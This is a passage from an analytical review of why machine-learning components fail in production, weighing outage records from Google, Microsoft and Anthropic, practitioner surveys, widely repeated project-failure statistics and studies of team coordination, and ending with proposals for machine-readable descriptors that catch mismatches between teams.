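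Google's experience shows that an organisation can manage with weak contracts if it invests enough. According to Katsiapis and colleagues, by 2020 its main platform was producing tens of thousands of models a day, with built-in steps for validating data and models. An earlier Google platform, begun in 2007, had tools for detecting skew. Their history gives no failure rate, so it is hard to say how much trouble remained.

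### Missing information or a difficult component?

Somebody who holds the first view has a good reply to the threshold example, which is that one sentence would have prevented the failure: "The reviewers can take 25,000 cases a day, so no more than 2.5% of transactions may score above 0.8." The software engineer knew this, or could have found out, and the data scientist did not. By the criteria of the 2021 mismatch study, this is an ordinary ML mismatch. The failure does not even require machine learning, since the reviewers would be overloaded in the same way if an engineer rescaled a hand-written risk formula.

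Evidence for the fourth view must come from cases in which nobody had the missing fact. Before the data scientist ran the new model on current transactions, nobody could have known that it would flag 5% of them. Somebody had to measure that rate, and will have to measure it again after every retraining. This takes little work with one known threshold, but a company with hundreds of clients, each with private thresholds, may be unable to do it for all of them.

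Two studies would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could follow teams that wrote down every threshold and data source they knew of, and count the failures that still occurred. The first view predicts few failures, while the fourth predicts a steady number, concentrated after retraining or a change in the inputs. Researchers could also compare replacements of trained models with replacements of hand-written components that do a similar job in the same company. If both break the surrounding software equally often, learning from data adds little to the explanation.

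None of the papers led by Sculley, Amershi and Lwakatare made either comparison. Alenezi writes that a decade of later research has replicated and extended the findings of Sculley and Amershi, but that the size of the effects remains poorly quantified. The DoorDash case is the best documented of those above, and it gives the fourth view only partial support. The people running the data supply could have stated the delay in the features. The outdated entries came from a fault in an upload program, which had no learned component. The model did make both faults harder to notice, because they led to slightly worse predictions and never to an error message.

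## Fifth view: most outages are ordinary software failures

Many people who run large ML services think that most outages are ordinary software failures, like the fault in DoorDash's upload program, which an engineer could have written up without mentioning a model. A job starts too early, a server runs out of memory, or somebody releases a change without testing it properly, and the model stops working along with everything else. If this view is right, better communication between data scientists and software engineers would prevent only a minority of outages.

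The evidence for this view comes mainly from postmortems, the reports that large companies write after a serious outage to explain what broke and how staff fixed it. Most of the evidence for the other views depends on what people remember and choose to tell an interviewer.

### Fifteen years of outages at Google

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020), both site reliability engineers at Google, examined the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest continuous ML pipelines. The pipeline keeps gathering new data, training the model on it and sending the new version to the live system. They classified each outage by whether it was an ML failure and whether it came from the pipeline being a distributed system, one spread over many machines that have to coordinate. Most of the outages were not centred on ML and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

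*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022), a set of Stanford course notes, reports that two Google engineers reviewed 96 outages, 60 of which (62.5%) had causes not directly related to ML. In a 2021 talk, *Demystifying ML in Production*, their colleague McGlohon classed 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". By Huyen's count, 36 outages had something to do with ML, while 30% of 96 is about 29. The other seven or so may be related to ML without being inherent to it.

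McGlohon's percentages measure separate things, so one outage can count towards both. Between 30% and 60% of the outages were therefore neither ML outages nor distributed-systems outages. The share is 30% if no outage was both, and 60% if every ML outage was also a distributed-systems outage.

Huyen says that most of the non-ML problems involved scheduling or the handling of data. Either kind could affect the fraud detector even when its learning algorithm works correctly. Every night, one program imports the investigators' new labels, another matches them to payments, and a third trains the model. If the scheduler starts the training before the import has finished, the model learns from yesterday's labels. If the matching program uses card numbers instead of payment numbers, it marks every payment a victim ever made as fraud.

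The second example also shows how much the result depends on judgement. Huyen counts a failure as an ordinary software failure if it would also have happened in a system without ML. This example qualifies, because a sales report built with the same faulty matching would be wrong too. But Huyen also lists "data collection and processing problems" among the failures specific to ML, and a different reader might put it there. If Papasian and Underwood had classified ten of their 60 non-ML cases as ML failures, the non-ML share would have been only 52%.

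### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Two newer studies use Microsoft's incident records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers services that let customers use large language models over the internet. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers a platform for inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer. The platform runs large language models and some models for images and speech.

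| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to February 2024 | April to June 2025 |
| Incidents sorted by cause | High-severity only, number confidential | 156, all high-severity |
| Causes | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' use of the service 14.1%, operators' errors 12.7% | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
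| Share that automatic monitors detected | 61.7% (incidents of all severities) | 74% |
| Most common response | Improvised fix, 22.4% | No action beyond monitoring, 48% |

Neither list of causes includes a badly trained model or data drift. Most of the 2025 incidents came from the inference engine, the program that loads the model and computes its answers. About 40% of its failures were timeouts, in which an answer took too long, and 29% came from running out of memory or another resource.

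In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, the service ran without error but returned poor or inappropriate output, or its content filter misfired. The causes were often ordinary, such as faulty graphics chips, which could make a model produce gibberish.

Chen's team also compared these incidents with others from Microsoft's cloud. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. Repairs took about 1.7 times as long on average, and false alarms from monitors were nearly three times as common. Staff reassigned 14.3% of the human-reported incidents to a different team, compared with about 9% of those monitors found, partly because an automatic alert usually identifies the service at fault. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so newness may explain some of the difference.

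On the inference platform, repairs could also be slow. A quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to resolve, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours. Code or configuration fixes took the longest. Staff could recover faster by sending requests to healthy machines, but they did this in only seven of the 156 cases.

The pattern seems to hold outside large companies. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures reported by people running open-source language models themselves, and concludes that the main difficulties lie in the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than in flaws of the models. Because these are user reports and not outage records, they are better evidence of what is hard to set up than of what breaks later. Vardhan (2026), writing for the IEEE Computer Society, similarly claims that most AI failures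 begin in the systems around the model.

### A mismatch on file as an ordinary fault

Suppose the fraud investigators' manager moves the nightly label import from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. to include late cases. Nobody has told the manager that training starts at 2 a.m. and reads the same table. That night the table is empty when training starts, and the training program stops. A reliability engineer moves the training to 5 a.m. and records a scheduling fault.

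The Google engineers Papasian and Underwood would probably count this as a non-ML outage, but it is an ML mismatch by the criteria of Lewis and colleagues. Both classifications are right, because Papasian and Underwood asked which part failed, while Lewis's team asked whether somebody lacked a fact that somebody else had.

McGlohon names "unexpected / error-prone interactions between systems" as a common cause of ML outages, along with overload and poorly validated releases. We would expect to find wrong assumptions in such interactions. One of McGlohon's remedies, which fits the missing-information view, is to make sure that data owners know where and when the pipeline needs their data, and to agree on whom to contact when something goes wrong.

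The Microsoft categories allow a rough version of the same check.

| Category | Share of the study's incidents | Wrong assumption that could lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts (Ranganathan and colleagues) | about 24% | Somebody set a time limit without knowing how long the model can take |
| Wrong or missing headers, the details sent along with a request (Ranganathan and colleagues) | about 13% | The people who packaged the model and the people who run it expected different details |
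| Customers' use of the service (Chen and colleagues) | 14.1% | The customer did not know what the service could handle |
| Data that breaks the model's requirements (Chen and colleagues) | 6.7% | The author of the upload program did not know what format the next program needed |
| Configuration updates (Chen and colleagues) | 6.4% | Somebody changed a setting on which another component relied |
| Bugs across several systems (Chen and colleagues) | 6.3% | Two teams had different expectations of each other's code |
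| Hardware and its maintenance (Chen and colleagues) | 17.8% | Usually none, since parts wear out |

Wrong assumptions could lie behind all the incidents in the suspect categories, which make up 37% of incidents in Ranganathan's study and 33.5% in Chen's, or behind none of them if they were all slips or plain bugs. Wrong assumptions could also have caused some incidents in other categories. For example, an engineer who set up too few copies of a model during maintenance may have mistyped a number, or may never have been told how many customers needed.

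Even the high figure would mostly cover engineers who misunderstood other engineers, or customers who misunderstood the provider. In the case closest to a handover from data scientists, the code for adapting a model to a customer's data was incompatible with the code for running it. Engineers fixed the problem by rolling back the inference engine to an older version for users in some regions.

The timeouts show how hard it is to judge a failure's cause from its label. In one of Ranganathan's case studies, the customer-facing part of the system stopped waiting for long requests that the model behind it eventually finished. Streaming the answer, which keeps the connection active, reduced the errors. One customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% in a month. Perhaps whoever chose the time limit did not know about long requests, or perhaps the limit was sensible until customers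 began to send longer ones, and the failure would be called a timeout in either case.

None of the three analyses of company incidents records whether one person had a fact that another needed, so nobody can use their percentages to estimate how common mismatch is. The coding rules also tend to hide it. Ranganathan and colleagues gave each incident a single cause, choosing the one mentioned earliest in its summary when several contributed. Chen and colleagues gave each incident its most prominent cause. A summary that begins "the server ran out of memory" would be classified as an inference engine failure, even if it ends by explaining that a data scientist had doubled the size of the model without telling anyone.

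A better test would be for two people to reread the same postmortems and check each one against Lewis's two conditions for a mismatch. The reading would be manageable, since Ranganathan's team had five engineers label about 31 incidents each. Only insiders could do it, because Microsoft keeps the records confidential, and even they would need postmortems that record who knew what.

### Losses that never become incidents

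Incident records are best at capturing failures that set off an alarm. Huyen argues that ML-specific failures may be a small share of the total but can be more dangerous, because they are hard to detect and fix.

Suppose the large payment service sees 1,000 frauds a day and the model catches 750 of them. A server failure takes the model offline for two hours, and the service misses about 63 frauds that the model would have caught. The failure gets a postmortem. In the same year, recall drops from 75% to 70%. Cardholders typically have one to three months to dispute a payment, so it takes 60 days to confirm the drop. By then the service has missed 3,000 extra frauds, 48 times as many as in the outage. An analyst who counted incidents would record the outage as an ordinary failure and might not record the drop in recall.

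Huyen describes a company that had a consulting firm build a model to predict grocery sales. It worked well at first, but a year later the company was ordering too much of some items, which expired, and too little of others. The inventory staff corrected the predictions by hand until they became too poor to use. The handover was central to this costly failure, because the firm that understood the model had left and the company had nobody to maintain it. There was no obvious point at which anyone would have opened an incident.

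Both Microsoft studies excluded lower-severity incidents from their analysis of causes. Ranganathan and colleagues did so to concentrate on the failures that affected customers most, and they acknowledge that this may under-represent weaker signals. Many of Chen's low-severity incidents stayed unresolved for long periods because they had little effect, so a small loss of quality could easily remain among them for months.

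However, some apparent losses of quality are also ordinary software faults. According to Huyen, much of what looks like data drift in monitoring comes from internal errors, such as a bug in the data pipeline, missing values filled in wrongly, or the wrong version of a model. If so, better records of slow losses would add both ordinary software failures and ML-specific failures to the count, in unknown proportions.

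#### Unusual companies

Another objection is that Google and Microsoft are much better at running ML than most organisations. Google's engineers had been operating some of its largest pipelines for almost 15 years, long enough to find and remove most of the misunderstandings that come with a new handover. Smaller ones may have no incident record to study, and only 11 of the 28 organisations in the interview study collected telemetry.

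The direction of this bias is less clear. An inexperienced company probably has more mismatches, but it also has more crashes. Huyen thinks software failures dominate partly because the tools for running ML are still immature, and expects the ML-specific share to grow as the tools improve. By that reasoning, a small company should have an even larger share of ordinary failures than Google.

The more serious limit is that only a running service can have an outage. A model that engineers could never connect to the product, or that managers abandoned after a bad trial, leaves no postmortem. Many of the mismatches in the 2021 study arose before or during integration, so the interviews and the incident records describe different parts of a system's life. The Google result and the interviewees' accounts could both be correct.

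### Three faults that made Claude worse

In 2025, a series of infrastructure failures at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, lowered the quality of the model's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes these failures in unusual detail.

The earliest fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers Anthropic had set up for a coming version able to read much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load across servers, which caused more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected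 much more than others.

The next fault began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on one type of server. The fault sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a few Thai characters. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

The last of the three is the most instructive about mismatch. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token was occasionally dropped, because two steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary. But the workaround had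 also been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which now sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran beside it and whether debugging tools were on.

The engineers wrongly assumed that the workaround served only one purpose. By Anthropic's account, nobody knew about its other effect, so nobody could have told them about it. The failure therefore does not meet Lewis's second condition, and better communication between roles would not have prevented it. However, the company's public account does not describe who told whom what, so a mismatch behind the routing or configuration faults remains possible.

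#### Why the tests missed it

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. The company says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests.

A small fault can be hidden by a test's sampling error. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of those answers fails, the expected score drops by only 0.64 points, about half the standard error. A test that bypasses the live routing system would not detect the fault at all. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

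Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change. A communication problem is more plausible here, since some people could see the complaints while others knew what had changed. It would have delayed the repair but not caused the fault.

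Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) lists the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the earliest fault began. Anyone compiling statistics from such pages would learn little about when the faults began or how many there were.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, when users complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three unrelated changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API was unaffected. One change, highlighted on Willison's programming blog (2026), was meant to reduce delay by clearing the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, and users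 would naturally have blamed the model.

### Who handles a model-quality problem?

Cases like these raise the question of whom to call when a model's answers get worse. Underwood, who co-wrote the Google outage analysis, told an audience of reliability engineers in *SRE for ML* (2021) that "This question is unsolved." The talk describes two obvious answers. One is that the model's developers should handle the problem, because they built the model and know what it is supposed to do. The other is that the reliability engineers should, because once a model is stable, its quality usually suffers from causes they understand, such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong server setting.

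Underwood suggested tying responsibility for a model to its record. Developers would run an experimental model themselves, with few promises about reliability. Once they had shown that it worked, they could ask to have it promoted, and the reliability engineers would take it on with agreed targets. The conditions would include complete data of the expected kind, training that finishes on time, no sudden change in quality, and a model that loads and runs fast enough in the live system. For a model that the company retrains regularly, the recent record could predict the next version's reliability. A new kind of model has no record, and Underwood left that case for future work.

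By 2025, Underwood was leading reliability at Anthropic. He gave a simpler rule on the Google podcast *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*. If a model is new and bad, its developer should take it back. If it has worked for weeks, nobody has touched it, and five other models go bad at the same time, the fault is probably in the shared systems. Underwood also criticised reliability engineers who regard model quality as "not my problem". A payment-fraud model that flags every transaction as fraudulent might as well be down, even if every server is healthy.

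That attitude also affects the statistics. If reliability engineers think quality is somebody else's job, they are less likely to write a postmortem when it falls, so a later researcher will find mostly the failures the engineers considered their own.

The rule would have pointed in the right direction in August 2025, when several Claude models got worse within days of each other. It would have been less useful in 2026, because the product's own engineers had introduced the fault, which was in neither the model nor the machines serving it.

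*Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a still harder case, in a story based on a real outage. An online yarn shop gets complaints about "weird" search results, and its revenue falls. The ML engineer talks to customer support, finance, the model builders, the reliability engineers and the retail managers. The model has fresh data and a stable configuration, and there is no training-serving skew. Warm weather has shifted demand to lighter yarns, and the best supplier of them has almost nothing in stock, so the shop lacks the yarns the model would need to recommend.

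Underwood classifies this as a cause outside ML. Sharing more information would not have produced more yarn, so it is not a mismatch in Lewis's sense either. But the shop's buyers presumably knew about the shortage from the start, and a message from them could have saved the ML engineer most of the search.

In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood still list who should monitor a model's quality and answer the alerts as an open question. They write that, for now, it is mostly users and the people who built the model. Google at one point had reliability engineers test model quality, but those engineers had worked alongside the model-building teams for a long time. Many organisations have not yet chosen anyone. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the ML practitioners who responded did not monitor their models' performance in production.

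## How common the mismatch is and whether it stops projects

Measuring how often mismatch between data scientists and software engineers stops a project would require a list of projects, a record of which ones stopped, and the reason each one stopped. None of the interview studies or incident analyses described so far has all three. Researchers have instead counted papers that mention a given problem, practitioners who blame it, projects that reach production, and signs of poor coordination in open-source code.

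### Eleven papers out of 50

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 papers in which researchers had interviewed or surveyed practitioners. Nadia Nahar, who led this work, also led the interviews in 28 organisations. The team searched for abstracts from 2010 to 2022 that contained a term for machine learning, a term for software engineering or deployment, and a word such as "interview" or "survey". They found 341 papers, kept 39 after reading them, and added 11 from the reference lists. They excluded studies of a single team, studies that had interviewed only data scientists about modelling, and blog posts and talks.

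The 50 papers report 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, 4,758 in all. The actual number of participants could be higher, because seven papers gave no count, or lower, because some people may have taken part in several studies.

The researchers copied 520 passages describing a difficulty onto virtual cards, one per card, and regrouped the cards until everyone agreed on the arrangement. This gave 24 themes, and they counted the papers that mentioned each one. The table shows some of the themes.

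| Theme | Papers, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Too little infrastructure and tool support for developing models | 19 |
| Testing and debugging models that have no specification | 19 |
| Unrealistic expectations from people who know little about AI | 17 |
| Goals too vague to turn into measures of a model's quality | 17 |
| Poor data quality | 17 |
| Monitoring and later changes left until after launch | 15 |
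| Skills missing from the team | 12 |
| Teams poorly prepared for collaboration between disciplines | 11 |
| Hidden dependencies and entanglement | 11 |
| Training-serving skew | 7 |
| Conflicts over code quality | 3 |

Collaboration ties with three other themes for eighth place. The count leaves out three papers cited under that heading, and including them would move collaboration to seventh.

The rank depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the cards into themes. Missing skills and poor collaboration are separate themes, but six papers appear under both, and together they cover 17 papers, level with data quality. Adding unrealistic expectations, which the researchers filed under requirements, brings the total to 25 papers, more than any theme in the table. Splitting collaboration into vocabulary, responsibilities and silos would rank each part lower.

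#### Why a count of papers is not a frequency

Suppose 20 papers each interview 20 people, and one person in each paper complains about slow approval of new software. Five other papers each interview 20 people about handovers, and all 20 complain. Counting papers would make slow approval look like the more common complaint, by 20 to five, although 100 people complained about handovers and only 20 about slow approval.

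Nahar and colleagues also note that the papers had different subjects, so a paper's silence on a problem is no evidence that the problem was absent. A paper about fairness, for example, may leave out handovers because nobody asked about them. But 31 of the 50 papers set out to find difficulties, and interviewees who are asked about difficulties will usually report some.

The researchers also left out difficulties that concerned only a data scientist's own work, such as choosing an algorithm, so the 520 passages cannot show what share of all difficulties arises between roles. Nahar and colleagues think that machine learning makes some old software engineering problems worse, but say that their study does not support a direct comparison with non-ML projects.

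Some of the pooled papers, such as the Microsoft study that Amershi led, are also part of the evidence for the other explanations. Agreement between the two sets of evidence therefore comes partly from counting the same studies twice.

### What practitioners blame for failed projects

Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, came closer to the question by asking people why projects fail. Their online survey, which ran from January to April 2022, received 188 complete responses from 25 countries. Most of the 175 people who named their country were in Brazil (72) or Turkey (31), and only two were in the United States. The researchers had sent the link to companies they worked with and posted it on social media. Of the 177 people who gave a role, 58 were data scientists, the largest group, and 22 were developers.

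Respondents described in their own words the three problems most likely to make a whole project fail. A project counted as a failure if it never led to a released product or was cancelled because it did not give the expected results. The analysis covered only the problem that each person put first, which left 139 answers.

| Problem | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 31 | 22% |
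| Data quality | 12 | 9% |
| Managing expectations | 10 | 7% |
| Too little data | 9 | 6% |
| Collecting data | 9 | 6% |
| Incomplete or incorrect requirements | 9 | 6% |
| Lack of domain knowledge | 8 | 6% |
| Communication | 2 | 1% |
| Deploying the model | 1 | 1% |

One more person cited a lack of knowledge about how to deploy models. If the handover from data scientists to engineers often stopped projects, we would expect more than a few of the 139 to mention a similar problem.

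The answers are more compatible with a broader kind of mismatch. A data scientist who misunderstood the problem may have lacked a fact that a manager had, and 15% of the missing information in the 2021 mismatch study concerned a system's task and purpose. But in those cases the gap is between the people who build the model and the people who want it, and the software engineer is hardly involved. Similarly, the most common subject in the recorded talks that Mailach and Siegmund studied was the choice of product.

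The survey's design may have inflated the top answer. Before the question about failure, respondents listed problems for seven phases of a project. The first phase was called "Problem Understanding and Requirements", and none of the seven was about working with colleagues. Respondents who had just gone through these phases were likely to explain failure in the same terms.

The answers about single phases follow the same pattern. Of 138 problems with deployment, 43% concerned setting up the infrastructure for production and 7% concerned connecting a model to old applications. Only two answers mentioned communication within the team. Of 249 problems with requirements, 17 were about communication and one was about defining roles and responsibilities. Unclear roles were the most common complaint at the semiconductor company, but the interviewers there had asked about collaboration. Researchers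 hear more about roles when they ask about collaboration than when they ask about phases of work, where the answers are mostly about data and servers. It is hard to say which question gives the better picture of what stops projects.

The survey measured how common some of the conditions for mismatch are. About 17% of respondents said their projects did not document requirements at all. Notebooks were the most common place to document them (37%), which suits data scientists better than anyone else. Respondents estimated that fewer than 40% of models in production had any monitoring, and 39% of organisations in the interview study collected telemetry. Both figures suggest that most teams could not tell whether a deployed model still worked.

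### How many projects reach production?

Kalinowski and colleagues also asked how many ML projects each person had worked on and how many of those had gone into production. The share that had gone into production was 45%, with a published confidence interval of 45.1% to 45.4%.

That interval is far too narrow for 169 people. It seems to describe the precision of the average across 1,000 random resamples of their answers. An interval for practitioners in general would be about √1,000, or 32, times as wide, roughly 40% to 50%. Even this assumes a random sample, which the researchers did not have.

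Projects that have not reached production have not necessarily failed. Some were probably still under way, since respondents most commonly had one to two years of experience. Others may have been experiments. If the payment service tries three models for catching stolen cards and installs the best one, its success rate is 33% if each model counts as a project and 100% if the whole effort counts as one.

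#### The 87%

Researchers often open papers on this subject with much worse figures. Nahar and Lewis cite two in the introduction to their study of 28 organisations: that 87% of ML projects fail, and that 53% do not get from prototype to production.

The 87% figure goes back to a report by the technology news site VentureBeat (2019) on a conference panel with Deborah Leff of IBM and Chris Chapo of the clothing company Gap. The reporter asks why only 13% of data science projects, "or just one out of every 10", get into production, and ends with Chapo's advice on how to avoid joining the other 87%. The article gives no source for the number and doesn't attribute it to either speaker.

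The figure then changed as people repeated it. In a webcast advertisement, IBM (2021) attributed the 13% to "a study by VentureBeat AI", although an IBM executive had sat on the panel. The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021) rounded the 87% up to 90% and applied it to models instead of projects. In the research literature, the figure became the share that "fail" rather than the share "not in production".

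#### The 53%

The other figure is reversed. Gartner (2020), a research and advisory firm, wrote in a press release that 53% of AI projects *do* get from prototype to production, so 47% do not. IDM's *Gartner Identifies 4 Trends Driving Near-Term AI Innovation* reports a similar later figure from Gartner, with only half getting from pilot into production.

The press release does not specify whom Gartner asked, how many projects it counted, or what period it covered. It attributes the problem to a lack of tools for building and managing production pipelines, in a passage that recommends "AI engineering" as one of the year's trends. Kalinowski and colleagues compare their 45% with Gartner's 53% and call their own result even worse. But the 45% has an uncertainty of about five points and the 53% has no published method, so the eight-point difference is weak evidence that their result is worse.

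The 13% and 53% figures can both be true because they start from different points. If 13% of all projects and 53% of prototypes reach production, then about a quarter of projects (0.13 / 0.53) get as far as a prototype. The other three quarters would have stopped before there was a model to hand over, perhaps for lack of data or money. A failed handover could then have stopped at most 12% of projects, those that had a prototype but went no further. Nobody knows where the 13% came from, so this calculation only illustrates how much the starting point matters.

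#### The 85% and the 95%

According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, the claim that 85% of AI projects fail probably comes from a 2018 Gartner prediction. Gartner predicted that 85% of projects through 2022 would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. That forecast is about wrong results from running systems, not about projects being stopped.

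The newest reported failure rate is 95%, for AI pilots. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) traces it to NANDA, an MIT project that designs protocols for networks of AI agents. Its researchers interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 AI projects. Fortune's writer notes that NANDA might benefit if people believe current methods do not work, but saw no sign that this had skewed the results. In 2026 Tom Zehren, who heads the firm Info-Tech Research Group, called the source "an eight-page marketing memo" and "terrible research", according to CoderLegion's *The 95% Enterprise AI Failure Stat Is Wrong*. Zehren is not neutral either, since his firm sells its own research.

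People usually quote the 95% figure as the share of pilots with no meaningful effect on the business. By that standard, a model can count as a failure because it saved no money, even if it fits its software perfectly and runs for a year.

#### A failure among the successes

These rates don't identify causes, so they can't show how many projects stop because data scientists and engineers misunderstood each other. VentureBeat's article does describe a failed handover at Gap, though. The company's data scientists built a model of which clothing sizes each place would need, then handed it to an engineer, who rewrote it in Java and put it into use. About four years later, Gap noticed that it had been broken for three and a half of those years. Chapo's explanation was that "nobody owned it", and no data science team was there to keep working on the model.

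This project reached production, so it counts among the successful 13%, as does any model that later suffers an outage. A production rate therefore misses mismatches that appear after the handover, and it counts many projects that ended before a handover as failures.

### Signs of poor coordination in repositories

The two studies of community smells in open-source ML projects both use an automated detector, csDetector, rather than people's opinions about causes. It analyzes a project's code changes and discussions to compute 52 measures, such as who communicates with whom, how hostile the messages are, and how few people hold most of the knowledge. A trained model then predicts whether each of ten smells is present. Its average F1 score was 84% in its developers' tests on 143 open-source projects. Annunziata and colleagues ran csDetector through CADOCS, a Slack chatbot, while Cynthia and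 colleagues ran it separately on the period before each release.

| Smell | Annunziata: whole history (188 projects) | Annunziata: first and last of eight quarters | Cynthia: in at least one release (155 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condescending or uncooperative behaviour | 93% | 95–96% throughout | 100% |
| People pass on outdated or wrong information | 84% | 88%, 73% | 91% |
| Subgroups with conflicting opinions | 76% | 91%, 72% | 57% |
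| Slow, shallow discussions | 52% | 24%, 6% | 59% |
| Differences in skill that hold up work | 31% | 25%, 19% | 38% |
| Formal procedures that delay communication | 19% | 22%, 39% | 99% |

Formal delays, in the last row, are the rarest smell in one study and almost universal in the other, so these rates are unsettled. The difference is partly because Cynthia's team checked an average of 42 releases per project. If the detector reported a smell in only 10% of releases, independently each time, the chance of at least one report in 42 releases would be 1 − 0.9⁴², or 99%. Some of those reports would be false alarms.

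The measured frequency also depends on the length of the period analyzed. In Annunziata's own data, the detector found slow, shallow discussions in 52% of projects when run on their whole history, but in at most 24% of the same projects in either of the quarters in the table.

Some smells are so common that they hardly distinguish one project from another. Annunziata and colleagues found that the odds of uncooperative behaviour were over four times as high in projects with an organisational silo as in projects without one (odds ratio 4.34). But only 14 of the 188 projects had no uncooperative behaviour, so the ratio depends on how those 14 were split between projects with and without silos.

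#### Smells and admitted shortcuts

Cynthia and colleagues used a second trained model to find the admitted shortcuts. Its average F1 score in earlier tests was 71%, so it makes more mistakes than csDetector. For each of 36 projects, they ranked the releases by number of smells and again by number of admitted shortcuts, then compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

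In the 22 projects with a statistically significant result, the coefficient ranged from 0.27 to 0.73, with a median of about 0.46. The squared coefficient is the share of variation in one ranking that is associated with variation in the other. It is 7% for the lowest coefficient, 21% for the median and 53% for the highest. The published table omits the 14 projects without a significant result, and the median for all 36 is probably lower.

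The relation was significant in 8 of 19 small projects, 8 of 10 medium ones and 6 of 7 large ones. This could mean poor coordination does more damage in larger groups. But larger projects in the full sample also had more releases on average (51, against 38 for small ones), which makes it easier for a weak relation to reach significance.

Results for individual smells are mixed. Of about 130 tests, 42 were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, so the association is more than noise. But seven of the 42 were negative. In two large projects, releases with slow and shallow discussions had clearly fewer shortcuts admitted in comments, with coefficients of −0.58 and −0.54. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad communication leads to bad code, unless people who talk less also write fewer comments.

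Cynthia and colleagues also describe some project histories that look more like cause and effect. In one project, a programmer's comment about an unexplained rendering fault stayed in the code from release 1.1 to release 2.2, and throughout that time the detector warned that too few people held the essential knowledge. The comment and the warning both disappeared after 2.2. The researchers suggest that spreading the knowledge helped to clear the fault. However, a large rewrite by new contributors would also have removed both, and they chose the example because the two coincided. They acknowledge that their methods show co-occurrence, not causation.

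A stricter test using the same data would compare the change in smells from one release to the next with the change in shortcuts, which would remove much of the upward trend that both show as projects age. Counting shortcuts per thousand lines of code instead of in total would also help.

Cynthia and colleagues also cite a rare comparison with ordinary software. Bhatia and colleagues found that the median share of admitted shortcuts was twice as high in ML projects as in other projects. The difference could come from mismatch between professions, the experimental nature of the work, or data scientists being more willing to note what they have not finished.

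These samples cannot show whether poor coordination stops projects, however accurately it is detected. Annunziata and colleagues kept only projects that were at least two years old and followed good engineering practice, and Cynthia and colleagues required at least five releases. A project abandoned after three months because its data scientists and engineers could not work together would be in neither dataset.

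## Whether documents and automatic checks prevent the failures

If models fail to fit their systems because one role lacks a fact that another has, supplying the fact should reduce the failures. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute collected the 140 mismatches as groundwork for supplying such facts through descriptors, the machine-readable files that Lewis and colleagues had proposed in 2019.

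### Writing a mismatch as a condition

In 2021 Lewis and colleagues laid out how they would get from interview stories to files that a program can check.

1. List the properties worth recording about each element of the system, such as the model, the training data and the machines. The researchers drew these from a review of academic papers and practitioners' writing.
2. Take each mismatch from the interviews, find the properties that would have revealed it, and write the mismatch as a condition over those properties.
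3. Look for mismatches that no property would reveal, and for properties that reveal no mismatch, and fill the gaps.
4. Store the properties in a standard file format, so that a program can read the files and test the conditions.

Lewis and colleagues objected that existing templates for describing datasets and models were not machine-readable and left out information that software engineers and operations staff need. They also objected that the templates were more helpful for choosing a finished model than for building a system around one.

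The simplest condition is that two values must be equal. In the payment service, the model team trained on amounts in euros while the product team's code sent whole cents, and nobody noticed from January to May. With descriptors, the data scientist's file on the training data would list the unit of the amount as "euro", and the engineer's file on the operational data would list it as "cent". A program that compares the files would report the difference, and the teams could resolve it the same day. Other conditions are inequalities. For example, the model must not need more memory than the server has.

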